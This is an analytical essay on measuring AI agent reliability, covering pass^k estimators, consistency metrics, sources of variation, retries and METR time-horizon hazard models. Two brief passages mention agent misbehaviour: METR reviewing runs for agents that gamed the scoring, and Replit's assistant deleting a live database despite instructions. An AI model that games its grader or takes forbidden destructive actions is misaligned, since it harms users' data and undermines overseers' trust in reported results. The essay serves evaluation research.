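Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped airline scores at about 70%. After they corrected the answer keys and instructions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, moving it from last to first among the three models they tested. When the Princeton group removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved most. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because many of the faults were wrong answer keys, with which a correct agent fails every run.

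An evaluator can check for random grader error by grading one saved run several times. If the verdicts differ, the variation comes from the grader. Errors that repeat are harder to spot. To find them, someone has to read the runs that fail every time and compare them with the policy.

### What to settle before the first run

- Which of the end result, route, rules, cost and tone must repeat, and what harm follows if it does not.
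- The required end states, including the correct outcome when the agent should refuse.
- The forbidden actions, and which of them fail a run outright.
- The differences that count as acceptable, with limits in numbers for time and cost.
- Whether two competent people, given only the instruction and the policy, would accept the same results.
- Which grader checks each item, and which version of it, with no change until the comparison is complete.
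- How often the grader agrees with people on a sample of runs, how often it agrees with itself, and how many planted faults it finds.
- Whether an agent that does nothing would pass.

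## Repeating the same task

Once an airline has decided what counts as a correct refund, the simplest way to test its AI agent's consistency is to give the agent the same request several times and compare the runs. This works only if everything except the agent's behaviour stays the same, so much of the effort goes into preparation.

### Setting up the runs

1. Fix the instruction word for word, along with the policy, the files and the grader.
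2. Note the exact versions of the model and the scaffold, and their settings. They should match what the agent will have in daily use.
3. Save the starting state of every system the agent can change, such as the bookings database, and restore it before each run. Clear the agent's own memory too.
4. Run the task n times, each time in a new session.
5. Save the result of each run, every action the agent took, and the cost in time and money.

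If the tester doesn't restore the database between runs, the second run may start with a ticket that the first run has already refunded. An agent that rightly declines to refund it again would then look inconsistent. Notes left in the agent's memory can make it look more consistent than it is, because it can copy its first attempt.

Some conditions are hard to hold fixed between runs. An agent that browses the web, for example, sees pages that other people keep changing. In the customer service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), every run of a task starts from the same database, but a language model plays the customer. The model gets the same instructions each time, but its messages differ from run to run. Yao and colleagues want this variation because a real agent has to cope with it, but it means that the repeats measure some robustness as well as consistency. They also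 ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never completed for ambiguous instructions.

A tester also needs a rule for runs that break down for technical reasons. Rabanser and colleagues retried failed connections to the model up to three times, and gave agents five minutes for a τ-bench task and ten for a GAIA task. An airline might prefer to count an outage as a failure, because the customer still doesn't get a refund. When it compares two agents, it should apply the same rule to both.

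### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two measures of reliability, *pass@k* and *pass^k*, can give very different results for the same set of runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k comes from programming, where a developer with automated tests can generate ten versions of a program and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time.

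Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, and the airline wants to know pass^3. Cubing the success rate of 0.75 gives 0.42, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. If a tester runs it twice, the observed success rate will be 1 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0 a quarter of the time. The squares of these rates average 0.375, because a lucky result raises the square more than an unlucky one lowers it.

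A better method is to count groups of runs. Eight runs contain 56 different groups of three, and 20 of those groups consist only of successes. The estimate is therefore 20/56, or 0.36. Each group of three is a fair sample of three independent runs, so the share of all-successful groups is correct on average. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and c is the number of successes, the estimates for one task are:

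pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is 1 minus the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass@3 is exactly 1, because only two runs failed and any group of three must include a success. The agent could still fail three times in a row, and an estimate for a single task is always rough with so few runs. The tester calculates each figure for each task, then averages over all the tasks.

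### Two agents that both average 80%

Averaging in this order matters because the success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k. For example, two agents could both have an average success rate of 80% on the same ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight and never the other two, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
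| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997. Extra runs don't change the steady agent's score on either measure. An airline that must treat every customer alike should choose the steady agent. A programmer who can test every result might prefer the erratic agent, because it will almost certainly produce a working version of each program within five attempts.

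These agents mark the limits of what is possible. If an agent's average success rate is 80%, its pass^5 must be between 0.33 and 0.80. Real agents fall between these limits, and their position shows how much their success rate varies from task to task. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it succeeded on about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%, which they took as evidence of inconsistency. However, if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must have succeeded almost every time on a core of the tasks and been erratic on others.

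*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer service agents in South-East Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate consistency from capability. The result is the chance that two more runs will succeed if one has. It is 1 for the steady agent and 0.64 for the erratic one. The 78% given earlier for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench is the same ratio. However, the separation is incomplete, because a more capable agent scores higher even if its failures are just as random. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task gets 0.25, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.81.

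### Outcome consistency and its bias

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that treats repeated failure as consistent too. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p). This is 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives the task's score:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

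*Outcome consistency* is the mean of this score over all tasks. The erratic agent gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, on every task.

The tester has to estimate p from the share of successes in a handful of runs, which makes agents look too consistent. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0. Over five runs, though, it has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring 1 (all results the same), a 5 in 16 chance of scoring 0.36 (a 4–1 split) and a 10 in 16 chance of scoring 0.04 (a 3–2 split), for an average of 0.2. With three runs, the average would be 0.33. The erratic agent would average about 0.49 over five runs, well above its true score of 0.36.

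On average, n runs show only (n − 1)/n of the true inconsistency. The Princeton scores come from five runs and are not corrected for this. Assuming every task had five usable runs, the correction would lower the lowest outcome score on the group's dashboard from 0.55 to about 0.44, but the most accurate agent's score only from 0.85 to about 0.81. The ranking would stay the same, but the gaps between agents would grow by a quarter. Without the correction, a score from five runs is also not comparable with one from three.

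Comparing runs in pairs avoids the bias. The score for each task is twice the share of pairs that ended the same way, minus 1. Four successes in five runs give 6 matching pairs out of 10, for a score of 0.2 instead of 0.36. Some tasks will get a negative score, but the average over many tasks will be right. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) also builds its measure from pairs of pass-or-fail results, but doesn't rescale it.

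Rabanser and colleagues found that a typical agent's consistency either rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder across GAIA's three levels of difficulty. They looked for a dip at the middle level, which one might expect because an agent should nearly always pass easy tasks and fail hard ones, but they mostly did not find it.

### Whether the agent takes the same route

The Princeton group compares the mix of actions in two runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each run's shares of action types lie from the average of the two runs. The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for runs with no action in common, and the group subtracts it from 1 to get a score. To score the order of actions, the group counts the edits that separate the runs, as in the refund example, divides by the length of the longer run, and subtracts the result from 1.

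A programming agent might search three times and then make one edit in its first run, but search once and then make three edits in its second. These runs score 0.81 for their mix of actions and 0.5 for the order of those actions, although the agent searched first and edited afterwards both times. The order score is lower only because the number of searches and edits changed.

This affects how to read the group's finding that agents choose similar actions but vary their order. Under these two formulas, the order score can never be higher than the mix score, because any difference in the mix also takes edits to remove, and those edits lower the order score. Only the size of the gap between the two scores is therefore informative.

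Raj and colleagues report some large gaps on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to repair. Codex with GPT-5-mini scored 0.97 for its mix of actions and 0.58 for their order, and OpenHands, an open scaffold, with Kimi-K2 scored 0.93 and 0.55. However, the runs were not identical repeats, because in some of them the researchers had moved the description of the fault from the instruction to a simulated issue tracker. An agent needs extra steps to fetch the description, so part of the gap comes from this change rather than from randomness.

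The same researchers also gave more weight to differences near the end of a run, because early ones may only reflect how an agent gathers information. Codex's order score on the software repairs then rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so most of its variation came early. On a set of data-processing tasks, the score for OpenHands fell from 0.43 to 0.36. This suggests that its runs differed late, as the agent put its results together, and late differences should worry an auditor more than early ones.

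All these scores depend on what the tester counts as one action. If the log records only "ran a command", a search and a deletion look the same. Raj and colleagues had this problem when they tried to sort runs into distinct strategies, and concluded that a useful comparison must include details such as the content of each command.

To measure how consistent an agent's costs are, the Princeton group divides their standard deviation over the runs by their mean and converts this ratio to a score that falls as the ratio grows. If the standard deviation is half the mean, for example, the score is 0.61. Most agents' costs varied more on harder GAIA tasks, so a budget based on easy tasks may be far too low for hard ones.

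### Where the variation comes from

Random sampling of tokens is the best-known cause of differences between runs, and setting the temperature to zero removes it. But the providers of the reasoning models that Rabanser and colleagues tested do not let users set the temperature, so anyone testing those models has to accept the provider's sampling settings.

Thinking Machines found that a model's answers can change with the load on the server, even at temperature zero. Its work argues that the usual cause is not the one many engineers had blamed, parallel processors finishing their parts of a calculation in an unpredictable order, and that the same problem would arise on other kinds of chip (quoted in a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for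 running open models, built on this work and adopted calculations whose results do not depend on how many requests the server processes together in a batch.

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore remove this source of variation, but a customer of a hosted model can't, and doesn't know how busy the server is. It makes sense to spread the runs over different times of day, because runs all done in one quiet hour may vary less than the agent's behaviour does over a working week.

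Runs can also differ for reasons outside the model's arithmetic. A web page may load more slowly, an unclear instruction may allow two readings, or the agent may choose a different plan. The tester can't tell which of these was responsible just by comparing two runs with different results, and so has to change one of them at a time.

### Testing the causes on a desktop computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. They first had GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, attempt every task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so on roughly four tasks in ten it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

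The team removed randomness from three smaller open models by setting the temperature to zero and using calculations that do not depend on the batch. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. The researchers suggest that an agent with no randomness adapts less well to small changes on the screen. Results still varied between runs, with OpenCUA succeeding in 25.9% of single runs but solving only 18.0% of tasks every time. Since the model would now have produced the same action from the same screen, the remaining variation must have come mainly from the computer itself. Adding a fixed plan for each model did not consistently help.

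For the other causes, the team used three stronger models. The table gives the share of tasks that each solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
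| The same, after a second round of planning | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Cosmetic changes, which should not have mattered, clearly reduced Claude's consistency. The drop for GPT-5 was smaller and could be chance.

Clearer instructions helped all three models. One task originally asked the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using his Google Scholar page. The new version gave the file's location, listed the six columns in order and specified which citation figures and publication to use. The success rate on single runs rose too, from 57.6% to 68.1% for GPT-5, so some of the improvement came from solving more tasks rather than from steadier behaviour. Dividing the success rate across all three runs by the single-run rate, as *SEATauBench* does, gives 0.79 for GPT-5 before the change and 0.85 after. Claude's ratio also rose, from 0.87 to 0.92, but Kimi's fell from 0.70 to 0.69.

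These gains are probably larger than a user could expect from careful wording, because the new instructions drew on the grading program and described what it would check, which an ordinary user can't know. But an airline that has written its own list of required end states can do something similar by putting that list in the instruction.

Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers think the plans Claude received were incomplete because it often solved tasks by writing code, which changed the computer in ways their analysis of the screenshots missed. They also told the planning system which earlier runs had succeeded, and a company would need a dependable grader to do the same.

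The study does not estimate how much each cause contributes to unreliability. The randomness tests used different models from the other tests, and the effects may overlap, since a vague instruction leaves more room for different plans. But for GPT-5, the change in wording alone added 12 percentage points, so a tester who finds inconsistent results should reread the instruction before attributing them to the model.

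### When another attempt helps

If failures are random and someone can recognise them, the agent can try again. The erratic agent with an 80% success rate fails twice in a row 4% of the time, and three times in a row less than 1% of the time. The steady agent gains nothing from retrying, because it will fail the same two tasks however often it tries.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed up to five retries after a failure. When the agent was told only that it had failed, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose to 55.7% for GPT-5 and 49.6% for Kimi. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, the share rose to 63.2% for GPT-5 and 63.4% for Kimi. Clearer instructions without any retries did slightly better than retries without an explanation for GPT-5 and Claude, but much worse for Kimi. Both kinds of retry depended on a grader that already had the correct result, whereas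 an airline might learn of a failed refund only when the customer complains.

Voting does not require anyone to know the right answer. If the erratic agent decides three times whether a customer is owed a refund and the airline takes the majority answer, the decision will be right about 90% of the time instead of 80%. But on a task where the agent is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three lowers that to 35%. Voting also requires results that can match, so it works for yes-or-no decisions but not for long reports. As with repeated grading, the errors must also be independent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that using several different models may not ensure this, because models often share training data and make the same mistakes.

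Neither method can undo an action. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's programming assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A tester can restore the database after such a run, but the company's customers would already have lost their data. Further attempts can add to the damage. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting something important in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in five runs is almost 5%. If a run fails only because the agent issued a refund without sending the confirmation, a full retry may refund the customer twice.

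The airline can still repeat the task safely if it separates the decision from the payment. The agent can work through the request several times on a copy of the database, and the airline can compare the proposed refunds and pay once. If the proposed refunds differ, a member of staff can review the case before the airline pays.

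## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

An airline that tests its agent by repeating one refund request learns how consistently the agent handles that request. It learns little about how the agent would handle a job ten times as long, such as rebooking a tour group after a cancelled flight, where each booking affects which seats are left for the next. Testers predict how an agent will do on longer work by measuring its success rate on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known measure of this kind is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

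### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. One very slow attempt changes this mean less than it would change an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who checked the task for faults.

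An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for agents that gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits success against the logarithm of human time with this curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how steeply success falls as t increases. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which predicted success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way, and if β is 1, it is a quarter of h.

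The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so it treats a rise from 3 to 30 minutes as the same increase in difficulty as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so progressing from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

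A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

Even at lengths close to its 50% horizon, a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

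### The latest values and the 16-hour limit

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. That month it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite of tasks, which has few that long. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of those take a person eight hours or more. If an agent completes most of the 31, it fails too few tasks to show at what length its success rate drops to 50%.

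METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

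Both findings matter to anyone applying a time horizon to their own work. METR (2026) acknowledges that the tasks in its main collection are all self-contained, although most jobs that take people months require collaboration. None involves going back and forth with a person, so the horizon doesn't show how an agent would do with a manager's feedback. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's figures for work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

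METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably. Since employers often need success rates that high, other researchers have tried to calculate the 99% horizon from the shape of the curve.

### If the chance of failure stays constant

The *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is the same for every minute a human would need to do the task. The success rate then falls with task length as the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample falls with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life.

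Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour. To complete a two-hour task, it must get through two one-hour stretches, each with a 50% chance, so it succeeds 25% of the time. On a three-hour task it succeeds 12.5% of the time. In general:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Solving for t gives the length at which the success rate is p:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For an 80% success rate, the ratio of logarithms is 0.322, so the agent with a one-hour horizon can handle tasks of up to about 19 minutes. For 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, which gives 52 seconds. Raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times shorter.

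Ord thinks a constant hazard would arise if a task consisted of many small steps, the agent had to get all of them right, and it seldom recovered from a mistake. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to complete a two-day job. If it has a 50% chance of getting through one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through two.

The constant-hazard model fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, a constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error, but he did not compare the curves with a formal statistical test and called for one.

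People's success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where the model predicts only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of every 1.5 hours.) This may be because people are better than AI systems at correcting their own mistakes. Ord also suggested that the data might combine skilled people with less skilled ones, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard.

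### If the chance of failure falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to study how machines wear out. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The number k is called the shape. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a shape above 1 means the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing machine. If the shape is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. Hamilton's estimate for people was about 0.37.

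The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. METR's curve uses an assumed β of 1, which is close to the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success rate on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull with shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

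A lower shape therefore means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. With the same one-hour horizon and a shape of 0.37, people would complete a four-hour task 31% of the time but would reach 80% only on tasks of under 3 minutes.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because the Weibull shape parameter was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin each time. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a Weibull curve includes constant hazard as a special case and so can never fit worse. The shape parameter had also changed little as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout the task.

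Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower, more human-like shape would have explained this exactly, but its estimated shape was similar to that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspects that there is too little data on any single model to be sure.

Ord also calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. (The gap in the table is smaller, about twelvefold, because it depends on the values chosen for β and the shape.) The two curves differ mainly where METR has few results. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he accepts that the data are not enough to decide between the curves. A company that needs 99% success should therefore test the agent on tasks of the length it plans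 to hand over, rather than calculate a maximum length from a published 50% horizon.

### How easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

METR's one-hour and two-hour tasks are different tasks, so the curve of success against task length reflects both how the risk of failure changes during a task and how much tasks differ in difficulty. Ruiqi Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (preprint, November 2026) that the curve alone cannot separate these two effects.

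Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, whatever their length. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, so the hazard is constant within each type of task.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% |
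| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 36.5% |

The averages make the hazard appear to fall steeply, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail at a given task as it works. Half the runs fail by the end of the first hour, but the success rate then drops only from 50% to 41%, as if just 18% of the remaining runs failed in the second hour. This happens because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by the second hour, so the average depends mostly on the easy ones.

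Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and demographers have known about the problem for decades. Zhao shows that if β is 1 or less, which means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mix of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve as METR's. A mix of tasks with rising hazards can too. The curve can only rule out a hazard that falls very steeply, because the shape parameter within tasks can't be lower than β.

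The same limit applies to Hamilton's Weibull curves. Zhao simulated tasks that had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to the results. Its shape parameter was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that persuaded Ord. A low shape parameter is therefore not evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, though Hamilton may still be right that it does.

### What a second run adds

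Repeated runs of the same task show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed twice in a row on 25% of them. Because the example has a mix of easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds twice on 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, an average of 41%.

That is also its success rate on a single run of a two-hour task. The match is no coincidence. When the hazard is constant, a second attempt at a one-hour task carries exactly the same risk as a second hour of work. A tester can therefore compare success on two runs with success on one run of a longer task:

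- If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task.
- If it rises, the second hour of a long task is riskier than a fresh start. With a shape of 2, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is only as hard as succeeding once on an 85-minute task.
- If it falls, a fresh start is riskier than a second hour. With a shape of 0.6, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a task of about 3 hours 10 minutes.

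By the same reasoning, the horizon at which an agent succeeds in all of four runs would be a quarter of its single-run horizon with a constant hazard, and about a tenth with a shape of 0.6. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured this ratio on METR's data in *The reliability gap*, a preprint from October 2026. Zhao reports that the single-run horizon was on average 2.33 times as long as the four-run horizon in METR's older data release and 2.39 times as long in the newer one. At these ratios, an agent with a one-hour horizon on METR's measure would have a horizon of about 25 minutes for four successes in a row.

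Merlet Echavarría presents this as a gap in reliability and doesn't draw conclusions about hazards. But under Zhao's model, ratios that far below 4 correspond to a shape of about 1.6, which means a rising hazard. As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, agents in METR's tests tend to succeed repeatedly on the same tasks. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs of a task ended the same way in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

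### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied the two-run comparison to both of METR's public data releases, the older with 170 tasks and the newer with 228. Across more than 600 estimates, which varied the models and how tasks were selected, no 95% confidence interval included only falling hazards. Zhao does not conclude from this that the hazard never falls, because many of the intervals were wide enough to include a constant or falling hazard.

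For the strongest models, the results pointed towards a rising hazard, more clearly in the older data release than in the newer one. Zhao looked at models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes and compared runs from different batches, to avoid faults that affect runs launched together. In the older release, the intervals for all five such models lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. In the newer release, only five of the ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and the intervals for three of those five lay entirely on that side.

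How METR obtained the human times mattered more. Nine of the ten strongest models seemed to have a rising hazard when Zhao used all pairs of runs in the newer release, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with people. Zhao does not know why. The 50% horizon also depends on the suite. Zhao calculates that GPT-5's is 121 minutes in the older release and 241 minutes in the newer one.

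The method also depends on several assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify. The first is that runs of the same task are independent. If a faulty server makes both runs fail, the agent looks more consistent from run to run than it is, and the hazard seems to rise. Comparing runs from different batches removes this problem only if the fault does not last from one batch to the next. Zhao's check for such links between runs was weak, detecting a correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time in simulations.

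The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If METR's long tasks included a larger share of tasks that the agent can't do at all, the success rate would fall with length for a reason unrelated to the agent's hazard. The analysis further assumes that METR's choices of which tasks to repeat and which runs to leave out were unrelated to the results, and that the overall curve has the form METR uses.

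Even if all of this holds, a two-hour task may not be comparable to the first two hours of a four-hour task. Difficulty for the agent may simply grow faster than the time a person needs, in which case the shape above 1 describes the tasks and not the agent's progress through them. Zhao concludes that only experiments on the same task at several lengths can distinguish these explanations.

METR's data don't prove that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so a manager shouldn't assume that an agent which has worked for an hour without a mistake has become less likely to make one.

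### Experiments that vary length

Some researchers have built tests in which length is the main variable. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by estimated human time, with equal numbers from each field, and ran every task three times in each of two scaffolds. After they removed duplicates, 23,392 runs remained. In the simpler scaffold, the average success rates were:

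| Estimated human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The design balances the fields, but each group still contains different tasks, so the results have the same weakness as METR's curve. In document processing, the average share of the work that agents completed barely changed, from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest. In programming, it fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight actions.

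Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts, but they worked this out for two of the weaker models, and the same calculation gives the opposite result for eight of the ten models. The calculation assumes that tasks in the third group are four times as long as those in the first. Qwen3 30B, one of the two weaker models, completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, for the third group. It managed only 22.2%. DeepSeek V3 should have fallen from 92.9% to 74.5% but scored 84.8%. Tasks in the third group also take people at least six times as long as those in the first, not four, and a larger factor would make the predicted drop even steeper. The data therefore look more like a slowing decline, which a mix of easy and hard tasks could explain.

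They also point out that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the job in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They see this as a sign that errors build up. But an agent that fails at the first part has had little time for errors to build up, so the longest tasks may have been harder from the start.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) came closer to the experiment Zhao recommends, because the kind of work stayed the same while the number of steps grew from 2 to as many as 32. Nine models attempted four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of account balances or making a series of edits to a short text. A program checked every result. In one kind, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next, so it couldn't plan the whole route in advance.

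| Success on the hidden chain | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

A constant chance of failure at each step gave the best fit in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, so short tests can be misleading. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B made no mistakes at four steps and succeeded 87% of the time at eight. With a constant chance of failure, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time at 16 steps, but its success rate was only 13%. These models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the lengths at which they fail are out of date, but newer agents could show the same sudden drop at greater lengths.

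Mittal also reports that the hazard rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But those averages seem to include steps after an agent's first mistake, while a hazard counts only runs that are still correct. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to rebook a group of four passengers, one after another, and never recovers from a mistake:

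| Passenger | Runs still correct before this booking | First mistakes | Hazard | Runs correct after this booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 81 | 8 | 10% | 73% |
| 4 | 73 | 7 | 10% | 66% |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 66%, although the hazard is about 10% at every booking. Mittal observes that agents rarely recovered after an error, which could also explain the falling accuracy in the paper. The paper's estimates for well-known benchmarks are also unreliable. It gives an average success rate of 0.61 per step and predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

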